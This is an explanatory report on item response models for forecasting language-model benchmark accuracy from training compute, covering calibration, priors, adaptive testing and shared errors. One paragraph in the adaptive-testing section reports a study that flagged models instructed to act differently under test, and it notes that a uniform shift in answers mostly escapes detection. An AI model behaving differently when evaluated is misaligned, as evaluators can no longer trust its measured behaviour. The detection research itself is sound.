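# Forecasting benchmark scores with item response models that tie ability to training compute

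## What an item response forecast is and the terms it uses

An item response forecast predicts how well a language model will do on a benchmark from other models' answers to its questions. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, usually scored by accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. The model being forecast is called the target model, and it does not have to exist yet. Large models are expensive to train, so developers commonly train small ones first and extrapolate, and an item response forecast is one way to do this.

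The method comes from item response theory, the statistics behind most large school and admissions tests. The theory gives each test taker, here a language model, a number for ability and each question a number for difficulty on the same scale. These two numbers determine the test taker's chance of answering the question correctly.

### Items and the response matrix

An item is one benchmark question, together with the rule for marking it. A response matrix is a table with one row per model and one column per item, and it holds the results. A toy version with three models and four items looks like this, with 1 for a correct answer:

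| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |

Item 1 looks easy and items 3 and 4 look hard. Item 2 is odd, because the strongest model missed it and a weaker one got it right. Real matrices have many such cells, but the broad pattern often remains visible. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, takes the answers of 50 models to 100 items from a public leaderboard and sorts the rows and columns by their totals. The correct answers are then concentrated in one corner of the table and become less frequent towards the opposite corner.

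Response matrices for language models tend to have far more items than models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks but only 12 models. School testing, by contrast, has thousands of pupils and a few dozen questions. Having so few language models to test causes much of the trouble in fitting item response models.

One remedy is to put more information into each cell by recording a probability instead of a mark. On a multiple-choice item, a language model assigns a probability to the text of each option, and the marker takes the option with the highest probability (adjusted for length) as the answer. A model that puts 0.30 on the right option and 0.35 on a wrong one gets a 0, and so does a model that puts 0.02 on the right option. Recording the probability preserves this difference. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, the main study of the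 method this report describes, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) built two matrices from the same runs, one of marks and one of probabilities, each with 6,612 rows and 37,682 columns.

### The item curve

Ability, written θ, is a number for each model; a higher θ means a better chance on every item. Difficulty, written z, is a number for each item on the same scale. The simplest item response model, the one-parameter or Rasch model, uses nothing else:

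P = σ(θ − z), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

P is the probability of a correct answer, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the difference is 0 and P is 0.5. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, about 2.7, on every item.

That last property means that, if the one-parameter model is true, the number of correct answers, and therefore the benchmark average, contains everything the answers can reveal about a model's ability, regardless of which items the model got right. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the proof and the converse, which is that among models in which only the difference between ability and difficulty counts, the logistic curve is the only one with this property.

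Items do differ in other ways. On some, the chance of success climbs steeply over a narrow range of ability; on others it drifts upward so slowly that strong and weak models do almost equally well. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination d to each item, which sets the steepness:

P = σ(d(θ − z))

The slope of this curve at θ = z is d/4. When d varies across items, the count of correct answers does not fully summarize the evidence about ability, because a correct answer on a high-discrimination item is stronger evidence than one on a low-discrimination item.

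Both curves fall towards zero for very weak models, which is wrong for multiple choice. A model that picks at random among four options still gets a quarter of them right. The three-parameter model therefore adds a guessing floor c, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes as the success rate of a "minimally-capable model":

P = c + (1 − c)·σ(d(θ − z))

For a question with four options, c should be near 0.25, though badly written wrong options can raise it. When θ = z, the chance of a correct answer is now (1 + c)/2, so an item's difficulty is the ability that gives an even chance only if c = 0. Zhou and colleagues added a parameter that gives each item a ceiling below 1 on the chance of a correct answer, to account for questions that even very strong models sometimes miss.

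In this example, a four-option item has z = 1, d = 1.5 and c = 0.25, and three models have abilities of −1, 1 and 3. For the weakest model, d(θ − z) = 1.5 × (−2) = −3, and σ(−3) = 0.047, so P = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.047, or about 0.286. The table gives P for all three models, along with the values from the simpler curves for the same item.

| Ability θ | One parameter (z) | Two parameters (z, d) | Three parameters (z, d, c) |
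|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.286 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.964 |

On the three-parameter curve, each of the two steps in ability in the table, from −1 to 1 and from 1 to 3, adds about 0.34 to the chance of success. A further step of the same size, to an ability of 5, adds only 0.03 because the chance is already close to 1. A forecast for very able models therefore has to rely on harder items, which may be scarce. Zhou and colleagues found that item difficulties in their 11 benchmarks rarely exceeded 1.0, while the best models they tested had abilities well above 3.0.

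The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so whoever fits the item response model has to choose them, usually by giving abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability, and neither does doubling them all and halving every discrimination. A model with θ = 2 is therefore not "twice as able" as one with θ = 1, and abilities from two separate fits are not comparable until someone puts them on a common scale.

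*Item Response Theory* (Sijtsma and Junker, 2006), a review of the field, lists the assumptions that most of these models share. The chance of a correct answer never falls as ability rises. A single ability, θ, is enough to account for the answers. Once θ is known, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another, a condition called local independence. Pupils can violate local independence by learning during the test, which a language model cannot do if it receives each question separately. Ten questions about the same reading passage will violate it for both pupils and language models. In forecasting, the single-ability assumption is the hardest to meet, because one predicted θ is used for every item in the benchmark.

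### Where the curves come from

The curves predate computers that could fit them easily. In the 1920s the psychologist L. L. Thurstone plotted the share of pupils who answered each question correctly against their school grade and got S-shaped lines. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for test designers, traces the formulas from there along two separate routes. In the United States, Frederic Lord published the one- and two-parameter models in 1952, using the cumulative normal distribution as the S-shape. Allan Birnbaum, in reports for the US Air Force in the late 1950s, replaced it with the logistic function, which is easier to handle, and in 1968 he set out the three logistic forms given above. In Denmark, Georg Rasch independently reached a model equivalent to the one-parameter curve and published it in 1960. For decades afterwards, Rasch's followers argued for keeping the simple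 model and dropping questions that did not fit it ("data must fit, else get better data", as Benjamin Wright put it in a 1992 debate), while Lord's argued for adding parameters until the model fitted the questions. Most testing organisations ended up with the one-parameter model because it works with modest numbers of test takers, a practical advantage rather than a principle either side had argued for. That advantage also matters when only a dozen language models are available.

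### From item curves to accuracy

A model's accuracy is the average of its row of 0s and 1s in the response matrix. The expected value of a single mark is the probability that it is a 1, and the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. So a model's expected accuracy on a benchmark of N items is the average of its N item curves, all read off at the same ability:

expected accuracy = (1/N) Σ P_j(θ)

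Here P_j is the curve of item j, and the sum is over all items. This step does not require local independence, which affects only how far the actual score is likely to be from the expected score.

Suppose a benchmark has three items like the one above, with the same discrimination and floor but difficulties of −1, 1 and 3. A model with θ = 1 has probabilities of 0.964, 0.625 and 0.286 of answering them correctly, so its expected accuracy is 62.5%. Expected accuracy is 38.7% at θ = −1 and 86.3% at θ = 3. The benchmark's curve is flatter than any of its items' curves because those curves rise at different points on the ability scale. If all three items had the same difficulty, the benchmark's curve would be as steep as theirs.

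### Training compute and the two links

Nobody can give a test to a model that does not exist, so its ability has to come from something other than its answers. The usual predictor is training compute, C, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into pre-training. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A good approximation is

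C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of its Llama 2 model on about 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter version was trained on the same number of tokens and took ten times as many FLOP.

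A model family is a set of models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, such as the Llama 2 models. Developers also save copies of a model part-way through training, called checkpoints. Researchers can test each checkpoint on the benchmark as a separate model, so a single run yields several rows of the response matrix. Intermediate checkpoints are less useful for measuring the effect of compute, because training usually ends with a phase of ever smaller adjustments that they have not reached. Truong and colleagues used all 6,612 of their checkpoints in the matrix but only the final one for each model size when they related ability to compute.

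Pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, falls smoothly as compute grows. The part of the loss that training can remove follows a power law, shrinking by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in C. Accuracy may not change as smoothly. The probability a model gives the right option on an item can rise over many model sizes while the item's mark stays at 0. The mark changes to 1 only when that probability exceeds the probability of the most likely wrong option. If many items flip at about the same size, accuracy jumps.

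An item response forecast deals with this by going through ability. It has two links:

1. Compute to ability: θ = α + β·log10 C
2. Ability to accuracy: the average of the item curves at that θ

The compute slope β is the gain in ability for each tenfold increase in compute. The family intercept α shifts the whole line up or down and measures how efficiently a family's recipe uses its operations. At equal compute, a family with a higher α has higher ability. Calibration estimates the item parameters in the second link, the difficulties and discriminations, from existing models' answers. Given α, β and the item parameters, a forecaster needs only the target model's compute to calculate its ability θ and then its accuracy.

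The older approach also has two steps, from compute to loss and from loss to accuracy, but it fits a separate S-curve to each whole benchmark. Truong and colleagues count seven fitted numbers for every pairing of a model family with a benchmark, none of which carries over to another pairing. In their own method, which uses the two-parameter curve with no guessing floor, all families share the item parameters, and only α and β are specific to each family. No theory supports the straight line in the first link. Truong and colleagues observed it in models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards.

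Either link can fail on its own. Something other than pre-training compute may change a model's ability, or the item curves may be wrong for a model unlike those used for calibration. The rest of the text covers each link, starting with the questions, because θ has no scale until their curves are fitted.

### Items or whole benchmarks

Some forecasters treat a whole benchmark as one item. Accuracy replaces the probability P, and the benchmark gets a single difficulty, discrimination and floor. This is attractive because it needs only one published score per AI model, whereas modeling individual items requires each AI model's answer to every item, which developers often do not release.

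A benchmark-level forecast that uses a single logistic curve assumes a fixed shape, but an average of logistic curves is not itself logistic, and the difference shows up when the forecast extrapolates. The three-item benchmark above had expected accuracies of 38.7%, 62.5% and 86.3% at abilities of −1, 1 and 3. A single curve with z = 1, c = 0.25 and a discrimination of about 0.75 passes through all three points, so those scores fit both descriptions equally well. At θ = 5, the items give an expected accuracy of 98.7% and the single curve gives 96.4%, so the single curve predicts nearly three times as many wrong answers.

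Whole-benchmark scores also do not record which items a model got right, and this omission is harmless only if the one-parameter model holds. With item parameters, a forecaster can estimate a new model's ability from a small selection of questions (Truong and colleagues used 50 per benchmark). The forecaster can then predict the model's score on questions it has not answered, provided that other models have answered them and that the questions depend on the same ability.

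## Fitting the difficulty and discrimination of each question

Calibration estimates a difficulty z and a discrimination d for every item from a response matrix. The forecaster decides which models answer the items and how to record their answers, writes a formula for the probability of those records given any set of parameters, and searches for the parameters that make the records most probable. The forecaster then keeps the item parameters fixed and uses them to estimate every later model's ability on the same scale.

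*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies all of these steps to 192 chat models and eight safety benchmarks, which contain 5,255 requests and questions in total. A response counts as correct if it shows the behavior the benchmark rewards. On most of the benchmarks, that is refusing a harmful request. On OR-Bench-Hard it is answering a harmless request that looks harmful, and on TruthfulQA it is giving a truthful answer. Ability on these benchmarks is closer to a disposition than to a skill, but the statistics are the same.

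### Choosing the models that answer

Difficulty and discrimination describe an item relative to the models that answered it, so an item that separates small models well may not separate large ones at all. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives this dependence as a reason to rate items in some other way. If every model in the group passes an item, its difficulty has no finite estimate, because lowering z always improves the fit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped such items, items that every model failed, and items without answers, which left 5,067. This is a drawback for forecasting, because the target model's accuracy will include the items that every existing model fails.

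Clusters of very similar models can also skew the item parameters. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, calibrated six benchmarks on 102 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public collection of results. To avoid this problem, they left out models fine-tuned, merged or distilled from another. They also left out all relatives of the six models they planned to test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues were less selective. Their 192 models include 36 from Alibaba and several successive versions of the same product.

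### Marks or probabilities

The probability a model assigns to the right answer contains more information than a mark of 0 or 1, but it is not always available. Many developers do not reveal probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before answering has no single next-word probability for its answer. The safety benchmarks mostly call for free-form replies, which a program or another language model marks, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had only those marks.

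When the same researchers queried some models again, some of those marks changed. The median model got a different mark on 2.8% of the items in Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests, and on 25% of the items in TruthfulQA, where the judge compares the wording of the reply with reference answers and applies a cut-off. These random changes flatten an item's curve, so a low d may reflect a poor judge rather than a poor question.

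Average probability and accuracy are also different quantities. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong options 0.2 on every question has an average probability of 0.4 and an accuracy of 100%. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, compared probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard with marks from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, for 22 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. The average probability was consistently lower than the HELM accuracy, and most of the gap disappeared when they converted the probabilities to marks by taking the most probable option. Calibrating on probabilities therefore produces a forecast of average probability, which a forecaster has to convert to get accuracy.

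### Writing the likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of the whole response matrix, given the parameters. Let Y_ij be the mark of model i on item j, and let P_ij = σ(d_j(θ_i − z_j)) be the item curve's value for that model. If the marks are independent given the parameters, their probabilities multiply. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and fitting means minimizing its negative:

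loss = −Σ_i Σ_j [Y_ij log P_ij + (1 − Y_ij) log(1 − P_ij)]

Each cell adds a small amount when the curve gave the observed mark a high probability and a large amount when it did not.

Suppose three items have d = 1 and difficulties of −1, 1 and 3, and a model passes the two easier ones and fails the hardest. At θ = 1, the likelihood is 0.881 × 0.500 × 0.881 = 0.39. At θ = 2 it is 0.51, and at θ = 3 it is 0.43. The likelihood is highest near θ = 2.1, where the three probabilities of success add up to 2, the number of items the model passed.

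When questions have different discriminations, the condition at the maximum becomes Σ_j d_j(Y_ij − P_ij) = 0, so the number of passes, weighted by discrimination, must equal the weighted number the curves predict. Two models with the same accuracy can then have different abilities. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, warns that this can mislead readers who take ability for accuracy.

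The reverse also happens, and it matters more for forecasting. Takayama and Shimizu plotted ability against average probability for thousands of models on MMLU's high school government questions and got several curved bands instead of one. Mistral models and their derivatives made up most of the upper band, so at the same ability they had higher average probabilities than other models. The bands merged when Takayama and Shimizu weighted each question by its discrimination, but they note that the fitting condition guarantees this. A forecaster who predicts θ perfectly for a Mistral model could still underestimate its score.

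### Fixing the scale

The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, so the likelihood has no unique maximum until the forecaster fixes both. In the one-parameter model, the forecaster only has to fix the zero, because the common slope of 1 already sets the unit.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fixed the scale by assuming that abilities come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In their simulations, Takayama and Shimizu instead required the intercepts (−d_j z_j) and the logarithms of the slopes each to average 0. For MMLU, they standardized the abilities of a reference group of models within each subject, so each subject has its own scale. They also included a constant factor of 1.702 in the curve, an old convention that brings the logistic curve close to the cumulative normal, so their published discriminations need multiplying by 1.702 to match d.

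To estimate the ability of a new model, the forecaster holds the item parameters at their fitted values and maximizes the likelihood over θ alone, because refitting the item parameters with the new model included would move the scale.

### Joint and marginal estimation

Joint maximum likelihood treats every ability and every item parameter as an unknown. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) counts one unknown per model and two per item. Takayama and Shimizu's procedure is typical:

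1. Guess each model's ability from its overall score.
2. Hold the abilities fixed and fit each item's curve to the models' answers.
3. Hold the items fixed and re-estimate each model's ability.
4. Rescale to the chosen zero and unit, and repeat the two fitting steps until the numbers stop changing.

Because the formula multiplies unknown abilities by unknown slopes, this procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best one.

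Marginal maximum likelihood removes the abilities from the problem. It assumes a distribution φ(θ) for them, usually the standard normal, and averages over it:

L = Π_i ∫ [Π_j P_j(θ)^Y_ij (1 − P_j(θ))^(1 − Y_ij)] φ(θ) dθ

Only the difficulty and discrimination of each question remain to be estimated. The usual algorithm, EM, uses the current item curves to compute the probability that each model has each ability on a grid. It then refits the curves using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted each benchmark this way, then estimated each model's ability as the most probable value given its answers.

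Joint estimation is distrusted in school testing because every additional pupil adds an unknown ability, so errors in the estimated abilities keep distorting the item parameters however many pupils are tested. Benchmarks have the opposite problem. Each model gives thousands of answers, enough to estimate its ability precisely, but every additional item adds two unknowns, its difficulty and discrimination, which must be estimated from a small number of models. Marginal estimation does not solve this. It also requires an assumption about how abilities are distributed, and models on a leaderboard are not a random sample from a normal distribution. Takayama and Shimizu cite simulations by Jiang and colleagues (2026) in which both the small number of models and non-normal abilities were obstacles to reliable calibration.

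### Few models, many questions, and what priors do

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected close to a million marks, but each item has at most 192. If the weakest 100 models all fail an item and the other 92 all pass it, a steeper curve always fits better, so the estimate of the item's discrimination d grows without limit. With thousands of pupils, some weak ones pass and some strong ones fail, so the estimate settles at a finite value.

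A prior prevents this by penalizing implausible values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the intercept. To test the effect, they randomly split the models into two halves, fitted each half separately, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked the discrimination of the same items in the other. Without priors, the 25 items kept on average 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%.

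Other researchers deal with the same shortage differently. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* uses joint estimation with normal priors. Hofmann and colleagues use hierarchical priors, whose own settings come from the data, and fit the model with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters instead of finding a single best one. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* fits its one-parameter model with variational inference, a faster approximation, and uses vague priors that have very little effect on the estimates.

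The one-parameter model avoids estimating discriminations by assuming they are all equal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected that assumption on all eight benchmarks, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰⁹ each time, and the fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark. The two usual criteria for choosing between models, AIC and BIC, both reward fit and penalize extra parameters, but BIC penalizes them more. The two-parameter model had the better AIC on all eight benchmarks, while the one-parameter model had the better BIC on seven of them.

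AIC and BIC disagree because they penalize extra parameters differently. On OR-Bench-Hard, letting discrimination vary adds about 1,320 parameters and raises twice the log-likelihood by about 3,420. AIC deducts 2 per parameter, or about 2,640, which leaves a gain. BIC deducts the logarithm of the number of models, about 5.1 per parameter, or about 6,740, which leaves a loss. The researchers attributed the BIC result to this penalty and kept the two-parameter model. That is reasonable because items clearly differ in discrimination, but the split-half results suggest that 170 or so models are too few to estimate how much any one item differs. The comparison also treats the models as independent, which exaggerates the evidence.

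A guessing floor improved AIC on only one benchmark, HarmBench, perhaps because a lenient judge passes some bad replies. This result is only weak evidence about multiple-choice benchmarks, where models can guess the right answer. Adding a ceiling as well made the optimizer fail and gave worse fits than the simpler model.

### Beta-IRT

Probabilities are the other way to get more out of few models. Truong and colleagues call their version Beta-IRT. It keeps the two-parameter curve but replaces the distribution of a 0-or-1 mark with the Beta distribution, which covers all the values between 0 and 1. If q_ij is the probability that model i gives the correct answer to item j, the loss is

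loss = −Σ_i Σ_j log Beta(q_ij; mean P_ij, precision φ), where P_ij = σ(d_j(θ_i − z_j))

The precision φ controls how tightly the observed probabilities cluster around the curve. Their standard deviation is √(P(1 − P)/(1 + φ)), so at P = 0.5 it is about 0.11 when φ is 20 and 0.01 when φ is 2,500. Earlier Beta models for continuous responses used a different curve, but Truong and colleagues kept the logistic one so that θ and z keep their usual meaning and θ can be tied to compute.

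They tested the method on simulated data with 100 items. They drew abilities and difficulties from a standard normal distribution and discriminations from a log-normal one, then computed every P_ij. From these they produced two matrices, one of random marks drawn with those probabilities and one of the probabilities plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They varied the number of test-takers from 2 to 128 and measured how far the estimated item parameters were from the true ones, averaging over 10 trials.

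With one parameter per item, Beta-IRT recovered the difficulties from 2 test-takers with an error below 0.05 and a correlation above 0.999. Binary data required at least 64 test-takers to reach what Truong and colleagues call comparable accuracy. With two parameters, the error of Beta-IRT stayed below 0.7 throughout, and the error with binary data came close to Beta-IRT's only at 128 test-takers. An error near 0.7 would be large for difficulties with a standard deviation of 1.

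The noise level explains most of the one-parameter result. If the curve holds exactly, log(P/(1 − P)) = θ − z, and a single model's probabilities determine the differences in difficulty between all items. Noise of 0.01 around a probability of 0.5 shifts this logarithm by about 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. Two test-takers reduce the error to about 0.03, in line with the simulation. With noise of 0.11, one test-taker gives an error of 0.44, and getting below 0.05 takes nearly 80 test-takers. By the same arithmetic, 64 binary marks cannot bring the typical error in a difficulty below about 0.25, so the binary comparison looks generous.

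Noise of 0.01 may be realistic if it means the change in a model's probability when someone asks the same question again. Takayama and Shimizu cite measurements by Fu and colleagues (2026) in which the standard deviation across repeated runs was below 0.05 for almost all token probabilities and usually far smaller. But a model's probability can also differ from the curve in ways that persist when the question is repeated, for example because the model knows a fact that similar models don't or misreads a phrase. The simulation has no such differences because it generates its data from the same curve that it fits. With 2 real test-takers, these differences would directly affect the estimated item difficulties. The result is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much probabilities can help calibration.

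### The fractional-response model

Takayama and Shimizu's method makes fewer assumptions about probabilities. It puts them into the ordinary binary formula, with q_ij in place of the mark Y_ij:

loss = −Σ_i Σ_j [q_ij log P_ij + (1 − q_ij) log(1 − P_ij)]

The fractional loss is not a true likelihood when q is a probability rather than a 0 or a 1. It still gives sensible estimates as long as the average of q is P, whatever the spread around it, an approach borrowed from econometrics. Marks and probabilities can go into the same sum, so models with only answers available can be placed on the same scale as models with probabilities available. The Beta loss uses the logarithms of q and 1 − q, so it is sensitive to whether a probability is 0.001 or 0.0001, and it generally breaks down at exactly 0 or 1. The fractional loss is nearly the same for 0.001 and 0.0001.

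Their simulations used noisier probabilities, with a standard deviation of 0.11 at P = 0.5, although they call their noise formula a heuristic. Even with this noise, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with marks reduced the uncertainty of the item parameters slightly more than adding 100 models with marks. For both kinds of data, the uncertainty fell in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of models. Probabilities therefore give a smaller error for the same number of models, but halving that error still takes four times as many.

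More data sometimes made the estimates worse. When Takayama and Shimizu added models with marks to 100 models with probabilities, the errors in the item parameters rose at first, because their formula gives a noisy mark the same weight as a precise probability. Adding marks also made the estimates worse on MMLU, where the typical standard error of ability for the 22 models with both kinds of data was 0.13 from probabilities alone, 0.50 from marks alone, and 0.18 from both. These figures treat the item parameters as known. Allowing for their uncertainty raised the combined figure to 0.24.

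The MMLU calibration used 6,544 model entries, far more than the other studies had, but 3,697 of the 14,042 questions still had a discrimination of exactly zero, including 667 of the 1,534 professional law questions. Stronger models did no better on these questions than weaker ones. Such a question has no defined difficulty and adds the same constant to every model's predicted score.

### Information

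The information function of an item measures how precisely it locates a model at a given ability. For the two-parameter curve it is

I_j(θ) = d_j² P_j(θ)(1 − P_j(θ))

The information a question gives about a model's ability peaks at θ = z, where it equals d²/4. It falls towards zero on both sides, because the model becomes almost sure to pass or fail. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the peak. A guessing floor lowers the peak because some correct answers are luck. With c = 0.25, the information at θ = z is 0.15d² instead of 0.25d².

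The information of a test, I(θ), is the sum of the information from its items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is about 1/√I(θ). The table compares two tests of 100 items, all with d = 1 and no floor. Every item in the first test has difficulty 0, while the difficulties in the second are spread evenly from −3 to 3.

| Model's ability | Equal difficulties: information | Standard error | Spread difficulties: information | Standard error |
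|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.20 | 15.1 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.47 | 8.3 | 0.35 |

The test with equal difficulties measures ability more precisely for models with ability near 0 and less precisely for the others. Fitting a line through the abilities of small and large models requires precision over a wide range, but a benchmark of similarly difficult questions is precise only around one ability level.

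Similar discriminations also reduce the information a benchmark provides for a given average discrimination, because information depends on d², and the average of d² equals the square of the average d plus the variance of d. Truong and colleagues found that discriminations had a standard deviation of 0.14 on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, and 0.61 on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. If the average discrimination were 1 on both, the average of d² would be 1.02 on BoolQ and 1.37 on ARC Challenge. The difficulties on BoolQ were also closer together, with a standard deviation of 0.19 against 0.55. BoolQ's information curve was low and flat, while that of ARC Challenge had a clear peak. Truong and colleagues attribute their method's failure to find a trend on BoolQ to this similarity among its questions.

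Similar difficulty among BoolQ's questions cannot fully explain its low information curve. The area under a question's information curve equals its discrimination d, whatever its difficulty, so giving questions the same difficulty moves information along the scale without reducing the total. A curve that is low everywhere means that the discriminations are low on average, so BoolQ's questions probably also separate models poorly.

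### Adaptive testing

Adaptive testing uses the information function to choose questions for each model. It starts with one question, estimates θ from the answer, picks the unused question with the most information at that θ, and repeats. A model that keeps answering correctly gets harder questions. Testing stops when it reaches the question limit or the standard error is small enough. A forecaster can use it to measure the abilities of many small models and checkpoints with few questions each.

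Hofmann and colleagues compared three methods on 61 to 94 checkpoints from the training run of each of six models, after calibrating the items on other models. The methods were accuracy on random items, ability estimated from random items, and ability estimated from adaptively chosen items. One measure was how well a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank by accuracy on another benchmark of the same capability. The table gives the average distance between the two ranks, so lower is better.

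| Items per benchmark | Accuracy, random items | Ability, random items | Ability, adaptive items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from scoring by ability, and adaptive choice helps mainly when there are few items. But adaptive choice does more to steady the score from one checkpoint to the next. With 500 items, ability estimated from random items was slightly more erratic than accuracy (10.9 against 10.2 on the paper's measure), and adaptive choice cut the figure to 4.9. Adaptive tests also avoided questions with wrong answer keys, which tend to have low discrimination. A 100-item adaptive test on MMLU contained 0.01 of them on average, against 0.75 for random items.

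Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got a more mixed result. On three of their benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. By 50 items, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. They were trying to reproduce the full benchmark's score, which is a plain average over all questions, and a random sample represents that average better than a set of highly discriminating items does. *Position* (2023), a paper that urges AI evaluators to learn from human testing, claims that in theory adaptive tests need at most 20% of the items to estimate ability equally well. In its trial with 20 models on the MATH benchmark, matching the full ranking took about 60% of the items.

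Choosing items by their estimated discrimination also favors items whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so if the true discrimination of those items is 68% of the estimate, as on AdvBench with priors, they provide about 46% of the expected information. Without priors, the true discrimination is 28% of the estimate, and they provide about 8%. A test that stops when the calculated standard error is small enough will then stop too early. Hofmann and colleagues also note that their fit cannot rank the difficulty of questions that no calibration model solved.

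The fitted curves can also reveal a model whose answers don't match its estimated ability, such as one that fails easy items and passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a person-fit statistic, which measures this mismatch, to look for models that behave differently when tested. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible on HarmBench. When the instruction applied only to certain requests, the statistic flagged 80–100% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. When it applied to every request, the statistic flagged only 18–20% of runs under two wordings and 70% under a third. The statistic can miss a model that shifts all its answers in the same direction, because that model looks like an ordinary one with a different ability.

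### Shared errors between models

Multiplying the probabilities in the likelihood requires that, once the models' abilities are known, one model's answers to different items are independent (local independence) and different models' answers to the same item are also independent.

Models that share quirks break this assumption, and there is good evidence that many models share them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time on HELM's questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models agreed more often.

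Models often give the same wrong answers on other tests too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. On one of these, all 37 gave the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did.

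The independence assumption fails when a group of models passes or fails particular questions together in a way that their abilities do not explain. A question that every model gets wrong does not by itself violate the assumption, because a high difficulty accounts for it. When the assumption fails, the likelihood counts the same evidence several times. If the residuals of 12 models from one family correlate at 0.5, the 12 provide only as much information as 12/(1 + 11 × 0.5), or about two, independent models. The estimated difficulties shift towards how hard the questions are for that family, and the standard errors are too small.

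Priors do not correct for dependence between related models, and neither does adding more related models. Truong and colleagues calibrated on well over a thousand checkpoints, but these represent only five mixtures of training data at 14 model sizes. Takayama and Shimizu's standard errors assume that models are independent, and they say that related models can violate this assumption. Hofmann and colleagues reduce the problem by excluding fine-tuned and merged models, but this would not have caught a pair like text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3.

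For a forecast, shared errors matter most at the top of the ability range, where models agree most and the target model is likely to be. If the target makes the same mistakes as today's best models, difficulties estimated from those models will fit it well. Otherwise, many answers change together. Suppose 100 questions in a 1,000-question benchmark depend on one misconception, and the fitted curves give the target a 30% chance on each. The forecast then includes 30 correct answers from these questions. If the answers were independent, the actual number would usually be within about 5 of that, or half a percentage point of accuracy. But if the target gets all 100 wrong when it has the misconception and all 100 right when it doesn't, its accuracy will be either 3 points below the forecast or 7 points above it.

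## Testing how many separate abilities the questions measure

Forecasting evaluates every item curve at one predicted θ, which is safe only if all the items depend on the same ability. Suppose half of a benchmark's items depend on recall and have a difficulty z of 0, while the other half depend on a separate ability, multi-step reasoning, and have a z of 2. All items have a discrimination of 1. In two model families, A and B, both abilities are 0 at 10²² FLOP, so both families score 31.0%. In family A, each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to both abilities. In family B, it adds 1 to recall but only 0.2 to reasoning.

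| At 10²⁵ FLOP | Recall θ | Reasoning θ | Chance on recall items | Chance on reasoning items | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 84.2% |
| Family B | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.953 | 0.198 | 57.5% |

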